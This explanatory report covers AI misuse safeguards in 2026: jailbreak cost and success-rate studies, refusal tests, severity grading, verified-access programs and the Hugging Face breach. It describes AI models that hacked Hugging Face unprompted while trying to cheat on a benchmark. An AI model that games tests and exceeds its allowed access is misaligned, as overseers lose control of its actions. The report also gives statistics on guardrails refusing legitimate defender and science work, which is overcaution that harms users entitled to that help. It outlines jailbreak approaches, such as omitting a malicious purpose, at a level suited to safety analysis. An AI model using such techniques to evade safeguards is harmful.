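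FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. It used their defenses to set a minimum standard for safeguards. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure, but failing means that better engineering could have stopped attacks that are easy to find.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expected a novice to take far longer. But it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly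 capable model without safeguards.

Most of this progress was in biology. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who works at the institute, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If so, developers can't assume that a smarter model will be harder to misuse, and the possible harm will grow with each model unless they also improve the safeguards.

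The institute's findings date from before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for those two models. The institute's experts also work differently, developing new attacks against a particular model, while FAR.AI combined existing attacks without tailoring them to any model. An expert with enough time might well have jailbroken both models.

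Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the company's safety tests, has more recent figures for the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, the rate was 2.9% for help with biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the next day, the rates were 6.2% and 5.7%. This standard is much easier for an attacker to meet than FAR.AI's, because a single success counts even if the same attack fails on every other request. The rates are useful for comparing models, but someone building a weapon would need many accurate answers.

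### What refusal tests show about open-weight models

CAISI included refusal tests in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. It wrote 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, then submitted them directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

But when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building attacks on Chrome, even over hundreds of steps. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is openly malicious. This fits the accounts of hackers who got past its refusals by saying they wanted to protect their company.

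GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the same filters that ordinary customers encounter. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. The comparison therefore shows what users would get from each model, but not which company trained its model better to refuse.

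A test that uses only prompts can't show how safe an open-weight model is, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Prompt tests find a real problem when the model answers a dangerous question, but they can't show whether a model that refuses would still do so after someone altered it.

Which version of a model to test depends on the attacker. Testers who want to know what a skilled attacker could do should remove the model's refusals before measuring its ability. Testing the model as most people find it makes more sense for estimating what an impulsive novice would get. The two tests can give different values for the chance of success with an open-weight model in the formula for harm prevented.

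A test should also try each request more than once. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the model-ranking company Arena released results for 15 open-weight models on December 3, 2026. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on every model, in an isolated environment where the model could use tools. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests. A single attempt would therefore have missed nearly half of the requests that eventually worked.

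The most permissive model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of requests. If the runs were independent, with the same 44.2% chance each time, five tries would have worked for about 95% of requests. The gap suggests that the model refuses some requests fairly consistently, so repeating a request has limited value to an attacker. Calculations that treat every attempt as independent, like the earlier one for classifiers, can overstate how much persistence helps. Rewording a request may help more than repeating it, but Arena didn't test that.

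Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. A tester who reads only the final message would count this as a success for the safeguard, even if the model had already sent a fraudulent email. Tests of models that use tools should record what the models did as well as what they wrote.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did fairly well, complying in 8.4% of runs. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models in the same way, so its results can't show whether open-weight models refuse less often than closed ones.

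### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak that is cheap to find may still be harmless. It could make a model produce attack code that doesn't work, or explain something that is already in every textbook. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments can discuss them in the same terms. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
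- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can then raise the level but not lower it. It might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if there was no quick way to fix it.

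A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets level 0 overall, however broad or easy to find it is. This is why the Log4Shell jailbreak described earlier falls from serious to level 0, even though the model's output hasn't changed.

Capability gain also depends on whether the output is reliable. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so Anthropic would score the capability gain lower.

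FAR.AI's cost estimates mostly measure how easy jailbreaks are to find. A universal jailbreak that costs $58 to find could give an attacker no added capability on a task that GLM-5.2 does just as well. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that takes a team of experts several weeks to find could be much more dangerous if it gives access to skills that no other model has. A developer with limited time should fix the Fable 5 jailbreak first, before the technique spreads.

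The scale can underrate jailbreaks that help novices. It compares a jailbreak with the tools available to attackers, but some people won't find or use those tools, just as some blocked people never switch to an open-weight model. A jailbreak that restores their access to the closed model could do damage and still score zero. This is a fairly small problem for skilled hacking, but it would be much bigger if a developer used the same scale for biological weapons, where helping a single novice could matter enormously.

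Any grading system also depends on people reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and so has an interest in better reporting. Anthropic has opened a program for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. A developer without such a program might receive few reports and wrongly conclude that its safeguards are strong.

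### The Hugging Face refusals

The best-known case of guardrails blocking legitimate users happened at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. On July 16, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure.

The attacker first used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's data-processing system. Over a weekend, the attacker collected credentials, moved through several internal systems, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

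The company's own AI tools detected the intrusion by connecting warning signs in its security records. Its staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face started with frontier models from commercial providers, but their guardrails blocked its requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack commands and code. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

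The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves.

At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it and suggested it was a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In late July, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models had used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Bianco (2026) adds in *The safety penalty* that OpenAI had removed the guardrails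 for the test.

The guardrails on commercial models obstructed the defenders, while the attacking models had no guardrails. The incident is poor evidence about whether the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused to carry out such an attack, but much better evidence that the blocked requests were false positives, because the people sending them were investigating a real attack on their own company.

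Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers aren't meant to block benign uses such as log analysis and incident response. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers blocked a use it allows. But the case does show why developers should test their classifiers on real incident logs. Anthropic's classifiers check the files a model reads as well as the user's request, so a harmless question about a log full of attack code could easily trigger them, even though Anthropic's policy allows log analysis.

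Reactions to the case were stronger than Hugging Face's own conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an attack. His business depends on open-weight models, so he has a commercial reason to recommend them. But Hugging Face wrote that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

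The incident makes a strong case for allowing log analysis, a narrower change than the one Sacks wanted. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyze these logs, and an attacker gains little from help with reading records of an attack. GLM-5.2 did much less well at building new attacks in CAISI's tests, so the incident doesn't justify letting everyone use the strongest closed models for that. Developers can also exempt verified defenders from some filters, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have signed up for verification yet.

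### What blocked users lose

Bianco, who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to analyze malware or explain how an attack works, a security analyst has to do the job by hand. An attacker who uses a model without restrictions avoids this burden. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready.

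He says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company's account doesn't mention a delay and stresses how much time AI saved. His more convincing point is that Hugging Face had unusual advantages because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital or town council would probably struggle to set up a model of that size during an attack.

Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make closed models worth using despite their refusals. That may be true for explaining a suspicious file, but the measured lag of six to seven months in finding difficult vulnerabilities suggests that defenders still lose some capability when they have to stop using the best closed models.

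He doesn't quantify the penalty, but a security team could estimate its own. Suppose a team sends 2,000 requests during an incident, the model blocks 3% of them, and each block delays an analyst by 15 minutes. The team loses 15 hours of work. If the blocks all fall on analysis that everyone else is waiting for, the delay could do more damage than a 15-hour loss normally would.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from testing companies that ran into similar blocks when Fable 5 launched in June. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model also refused about 35% of the long computer tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

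Vals AI published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and another in which every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With the fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely moved, but the science score fell by almost 38 percentage points, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. For the score to fall that far, Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions, all of which Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Researchers use these exam questions to compare models, so it's reasonable to treat the refusals as false positives. A developer that looked only at the overall score could easily conclude that its guardrails did no harm.

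The fallback score is closer to what a customer gets in Anthropic's own apps, which switch to Opus 4.8 automatically. The stricter score shows what a business gets if it connects to the model through the API without turning on a fallback. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered the refused questions. Anthropic has since made its biology classifier much more precise, so the June figures shouldn't be used to describe current models.

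The ARC Prize Foundation decided not to run its main test because Anthropic's rule required keeping all traffic for 30 days. The foundation keeps its reasoning puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them, and the rule would have exposed them. This was a side effect of monitoring that no change to the classifier would have fixed. Other organizations with confidential data may face the same problem.

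### Building a better test of false positives

The usual test of false positives gives a model harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with similar ones that are unsafe, so a model can't do well just by refusing or answering everything.

This test is now too easy to distinguish between good models. Its prompts are also short, while Hugging Face's problem involved thousands of lines of real attack data. A model could therefore pass every question about killing computer programs and still be useless to an incident responder.

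A developer could build a more realistic test from work that people in the affected jobs have already done. Security teams could supply logs from old incidents with the private details removed, and virologists could supply routine laboratory questions. Testers would run this material through the public version of the product, with all its filters on, and record refusals, fallbacks and answers that leave out something important.

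The sample for each profession doesn't have to be huge. If a model handles 300 independent, harmless incident-response cases without blocking any, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate on such work is below 1%. But 300 cases spread across 30 professions would give only 10 for each, and a model that blocks a quarter of a profession's work would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 10. Developers should therefore test the jobs closest to the restricted subjects separately, with more cases for each.

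### Scoring both failures together

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which covers both failures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaks. The tests include harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

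The choice of weight can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a strict model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more permissive model refuses 90% and answers 95%. The table shows each model's weighted average under two weights invented for this example.

| Weight on refusing harmful requests | Strict model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the weight on answering harmless ones | 89.3 | 91.7 |
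| Four times the weight on answering harmless ones | 93.2 | 91.0 |

Neither weight is right for every subject. A heavy weight on refusals makes sense for biological weapons, but for routine questions about network security it would reward a model that refuses to help defenders. Anyone using the index to choose a model should look at the two rates separately.

The index also covers a deliberately narrow set of harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects that require judgment, such as bias and manipulation. This makes the scores easier to defend, but the index largely avoids the hardest dual-use requests. For example, a security tester's request for working attack code is hard to classify as either misuse or legitimate use. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles such requests well.

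Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without extra filters. This is a sensible way to imitate someone trying to misuse each model. But like CAISI's tests, it doesn't measure what an open-weight model will do once someone has removed its refusals, so an open-weight model and a closed one with the same score may pose very different risks.

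### Signs that a guardrail is too loose or too tight

A guardrail is probably too loose if:

- People can get past it cheaply with known attacks, and the help they get goes beyond what open-weight models offer.
- The model refuses a request that states a criminal purpose but does the same high-risk work when the user leaves the purpose out.
- Monitoring keeps finding serious misuse that the filters missed, or testers can make hundreds of harmful attempts from one account without losing it.

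It is probably too tight if:

- It often blocks work that the developer's own rules allow, such as log analysis.
- Most users rarely notice it, but people in one profession meet it all the time.
- Blocked users finish the same work equally well with an open-weight model, and there is little reason to think that wrongdoers would do otherwise.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks can be harmless, so a high share of harmless requests among those blocked does not necessarily mean the classifier is bad. Complaints could fall because the classifier has improved or because frustrated users have left. To tell the difference, a developer can run the same set of harmless cases through each version of the classifier and ask departing customers why they are leaving.

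A guardrail can also be too loose and too tight at the same time. In June, Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's cybersecurity questions, yet Amazon's researchers still got past its safeguards. In such a case, stricter filtering blocks more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate ones. The developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes the two, and should test it on the same two sets of cases to check that it improves on both.

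## Giving verified users fuller access and defenders a head start

With verified access, a developer checks who its customers are, loosens the safeguards for those who pass, and keeps them strict for everyone else. The check is useful because a classifier can't distinguish a security tester from a thief who sends the same request.

Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. If verification admits 80% of the legitimate applicants and 2% of the criminals, 7,920 legitimate users and two criminals get in. Criminals then make up about 0.025% of the people with fuller access, compared with 1% if the developer had let everyone in. Verification also blocks 1,980 legitimate users. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to measure the share of criminals it admits, because a criminal who passes the checks looks like any other customer.

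### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes three tiers that the company introduced in October 2026. The middle tier's name refers to red teams, which are groups that attack systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
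| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and applicants for the higher tiers must also provide evidence that they do it professionally. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report or client reference.

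Organizations must also protect their own accounts. Even the lowest tier requires a second proof of identity at login, and the higher tiers require background checks and devices that the organization controls.

The security tester who wants code to break into a login server could get it through an employer with Red Team Access. The employer would need separate approval to test a client's server, because the program normally covers only an organization's own systems. A freelance tester applying as an individual can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include writing exploits, even with excellent references.

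Approval loosens only the hacking safeguards, so the biology restrictions stay in place. Some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers will still block some permitted work by mistake.

Monitoring continues after approval. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company retains traffic from Mythos models for 30 days by default. But customers who already have an exemption can use the program without this retention, which makes it harder to spot attacks split across separate requests. Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the customer will do any human review by default. This is sensible for a bank with confidential records,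 but it offers weak protection if someone on the bank's security team misuses the model.

### How access widened in 2026

OpenAI started with a pilot that let many people apply for access by verifying their identity, which it announced in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it had built them a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

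In April, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, under a program called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose them because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

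The two companies' programs have since grown more alike. In August, OpenAI split its program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue removed GPT-5.6 Sol's system-level hacking guardrails, while Daybreak Red added a specialized model for testing exploits and advanced vulnerability research. Many defenders had been complaining about high refusal rates. Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, and Glasswing members moved into the highest one.

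OpenAI also varies access by model. According to its help page on Daybreak, it loosens the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Red users, but loosens those on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol for Blue users too. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red access and a further approval. If OpenAI keeps moving models into the broader tier as they age, its restrictions will loosen at roughly the time that open-weight models catch up. This schedule is easier to defend than one fixed rule for all models, provided that OpenAI checks before each move that open-weight models have caught up.

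### Giving out results instead of the model

A developer can also give people a model's output without letting them instruct it. Since August, Anthropic has offered customers on its Enterprise plans scans in which Mythos 5 looks for vulnerabilities in their code and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a user who receives only a suggested fix cannot ask the model for an exploit.

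OpenAI gives security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare access to its hacking models for use in their work for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the access stays with the security company, which agrees on the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings. A town council with no security staff could benefit from a frontier model this way without being verified itself.

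An attacker who has someone else's source code could still use a list of its vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scans probably add little to this risk, since anyone has been able to search source code with Fable since version 5.1. A service that delivered working exploits would add more.

### Verified access in biology

Access in biology has opened more slowly. In August, while Fable still blocked professional biology questions, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first scientists in a program it was building with the US government. The program became the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

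OpenAI offers vetted organizations looser safeguards on its main models, and has a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must show who they are and that the research fits their institution's mission, name someone to watch for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A university department can probably meet these terms, but a two-person start-up might struggle, particularly with the clause that makes the customer cover third parties' claims if someone misuses its access.

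Verified users still need monitoring, because an approved researcher could gradually turn to misuse. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system for biological AI tools modeled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. The developer would verify researchers and their institutions, screen the genetic sequences a tool produces for similarity to known ones, and watch for behavior that doesn't fit a user's declared research. Because the developer would have verified each user's identity, it could trace any misuse it detected to the person responsible.

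### Buying time

Verified access can also give defenders a head start. If they get a capability months before everyone else, they have time to fix the weaknesses it would help attackers exploit. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking and describes it as preparation time for defenders.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Toner points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year. Permanently keeping a dangerous skill away from everyone would therefore mean monitoring more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner thinks that would fail, and would seriously threaten freedom if governments tried it.

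She proposes treating the gap as an adaptation buffer, the limited period when people know what wrongdoers will soon be able to do with AI but the wrongdoers can't do it yet. Developers can lengthen this period by delaying the spread of a capability for a while, and testers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparations start sooner.

Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't need a frontier model. They include teaching infrastructure operators about new threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and that her lists are only sketches. She also warns that a buffer may be too short, or a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

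Her argument helps explain why a buffer of a few months helps defenders more against hacking than against biological attacks. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks. Building up vaccine production takes much longer, so preparations for biological attacks need to start well before a developer has a dangerous model to restrict.

### A timeline for one capability

The spread of the ability to build a complete attack without human help shows how long a buffer can last and who gets to use it.

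| Date in 2026 | Days since the preview | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for about 50 organizations |
| June 2 | 56 | About 150 more organizations join |
| June 9 | 63 | Fable 5 becomes public, with exploit writing blocked |
| August 21 | 136 | Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| September | About 150 | Anthropic's researchers report that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks |
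| October 6 | 182 | Anthropic's verification program has three tiers and includes Mythos 5.1 |

The buffer for this ability lasted about five months, or perhaps closer to four, since people were already testing GLM-5.3 in August. The first 50 organizations could use all of it. The next 150 got about 94 days, less than two-thirds of the five months, and Enterprise customers got about two weeks. Security teams that waited for Mythos access through the verification program got none of it, although they could apply earlier for looser safeguards on weaker Claude models.

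The head start was less exclusive than this suggests, because a few organizations can protect many people. When a browser maker fixes its browser, everyone who installs the update benefits. The five months also apply only to the basic ability, and the buffer for the hardest attacks that Mythos Preview can build may not have ended.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but an open-weight model with one of the most worrying abilities arrived only about three months later.

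### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first weeks, the company and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

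Fixing vulnerabilities has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's totals for open-source projects in May, and Anthropic published new totals in November.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
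| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws in November.

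The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of the flaws may not exist. The totals for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard*. None of this is likely to account for most of a backlog of more than 4,000.

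Defenders can now find software flaws faster than they can check and fix them. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and 94% of those reviewed were real. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, businesses using Anthropic's code scanner with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because businesses can fix their own code immediately, while reports to open-source projects usually have to wait for a volunteer.

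Some of the later spending reflects this. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly to patch flaws and automate that work. But the fund pays out in credits for using Claude, so volunteers can get help drafting fixes but aren't paid for the time they spend reviewing them.

The security expert Schneier was unimpressed by the May results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a "fantastic PR move", disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also complained about patching, and that complaint has held up fairly well. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't changed the details. Anthropic's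 tests of later models partly support Schneier's doubts about Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, since Mythos 5.1 was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws, though it was much better at exploiting them.

Users are still at risk after a patch is published, until they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Anyone can read a fix in open-source code, so attackers can use it to find the flaw. Slow updates were less risky before an open-weight model could use that information to build an attack. Now, as each of the thousands of outstanding fixes is published, attackers will try to exploit the flaw before users update. Defenders who patched during the buffer mostly avoided this risk, which is a good reason to spend the next buffer on getting fixes installed as well as on finding more flaws.

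### Small and foreign defenders

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need the most advanced defensive tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, at most about 0.1% of that number. A hospital or a small software project can be just as exposed as a bank but is far less likely to be invited.

Both companies have tried to fix this. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. Subsidies lower the price, but someone still has to read the findings and act on them. Organizations without security staff would probably benefit more from hiring a verified firm to do the work than from having an account.

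Defenders outside the United States have a harder time getting access. Cyber Security News reported that defenders of critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The government then allowed the company to restore the model first to a defined set of American organizations. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to American organizations when it launched in September. Anthropic and the US government still jointly review every applicant for the highest tier.

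An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists other grounds for refusal, including the risk that a government could force an organization to hand over its access and the risk that a company mainly serving military, intelligence or police customers could pass capabilities on. These worries are reasonable, but refusals on these grounds could exclude most of the security firms in some countries. OpenAI has gone further with allied governments. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That does little to help a power company in a country outside the alliance, which will face the same open-weight models as everyone else.

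Verification also takes time that a victim may not have. The attack on Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend, so even a two-day review could finish after the damage was done. Security teams should apply for access before they need it and keep a backup model that no company or government can switch off. Developers could also offer a faster temporary approval, limited to reading logs and analyzing malware.

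### Stolen and resold accounts

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser, and the risk of misuse grows as the program adds users. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 sells or loses their login each year. A program with 200 organizations of 75 users each would have one or two such cases a year, while one with 200,000 organizations of 10 users each would have 200.

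Anthropic's security rules are meant to make stolen access hard to use. Companies must limit higher-tier access to the named team, and if a company exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it fixes the problem. Defense Access allows API keys, the codes that let software use an account, only if they expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will not allow them at all. Seven days is still a long time, given that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured test network in a few hours.

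The rules protect less against a dishonest employee, who has a real login and an approved device. Monitoring might detect the employee attacking systems outside the company, but authorized break-in tests look much like real attacks. OpenAI agrees in advance on which systems will be tested, so software can flag any attempt to reach a different target without judging the user's intentions.

The risk of stolen accounts is a strong reason to limit the most dangerous tier to a few organizations, but a weak reason to refuse verified access altogether, because many attackers would get similar help from an open-weight model without stealing an account.

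### Companies that choose who is trusted

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies now help decide who can compete in the security industry. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered access to 150 more groups in June but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had chosen well.

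Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells its own code scanner, which runs on Mythos, and decides which security companies may build rival products on the same model. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model directly. That limit has a plausible safety reason, but it also shields Anthropic from some competition.

Early restrictions could even hinder defense. Anthropic had to revise its position in May to let Mythos users share what they learned about threats with others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

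The published criteria are better than private lobbying. Applicants can see what evidence they need, get a lower tier while they wait for a higher one, and reapply a week after a refusal. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Publishing approval rates by country and size of organization would show whether small and foreign applicants are treated fairly, and an appeal to someone outside the company would help those who aren't. Involving the US government reduces the company's power over the top tier, but it won't reassure a European grid operator that would rather not depend on either.

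### The case for opening access to everyone

Saxe's proposal to offer closed models' hacking abilities widely, under monitoring, would remove most of this gatekeeping. He cares most about who adopts a new ability fastest, and he expects defenders to because they are currently losing. Saxe argues that a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organization by traditional means, so it has less to gain from AI. Defenders also have far more computing power than attackers and can check software before releasing it.

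He extends the argument to open-weight models. He warns that if American companies stop releasing strong ones, much of the democratic world could end up running Chinese models with permission to execute commands on its servers. He considers this more dangerous than the extra help American releases would give attackers.

Saxe and Toner agree that restriction can't last and that defenders should hurry, but they disagree about whether a delay of a few months is worth having. The evidence from 2026 gives each of them some support. Businesses that fixed their own code with a public model moved quickly, as Saxe would expect. But the open-source backlog shows that many defenders can't act on what they already know. Releasing a stronger model to everyone would not have given them more maintainers, and attackers would have had it during those months too.

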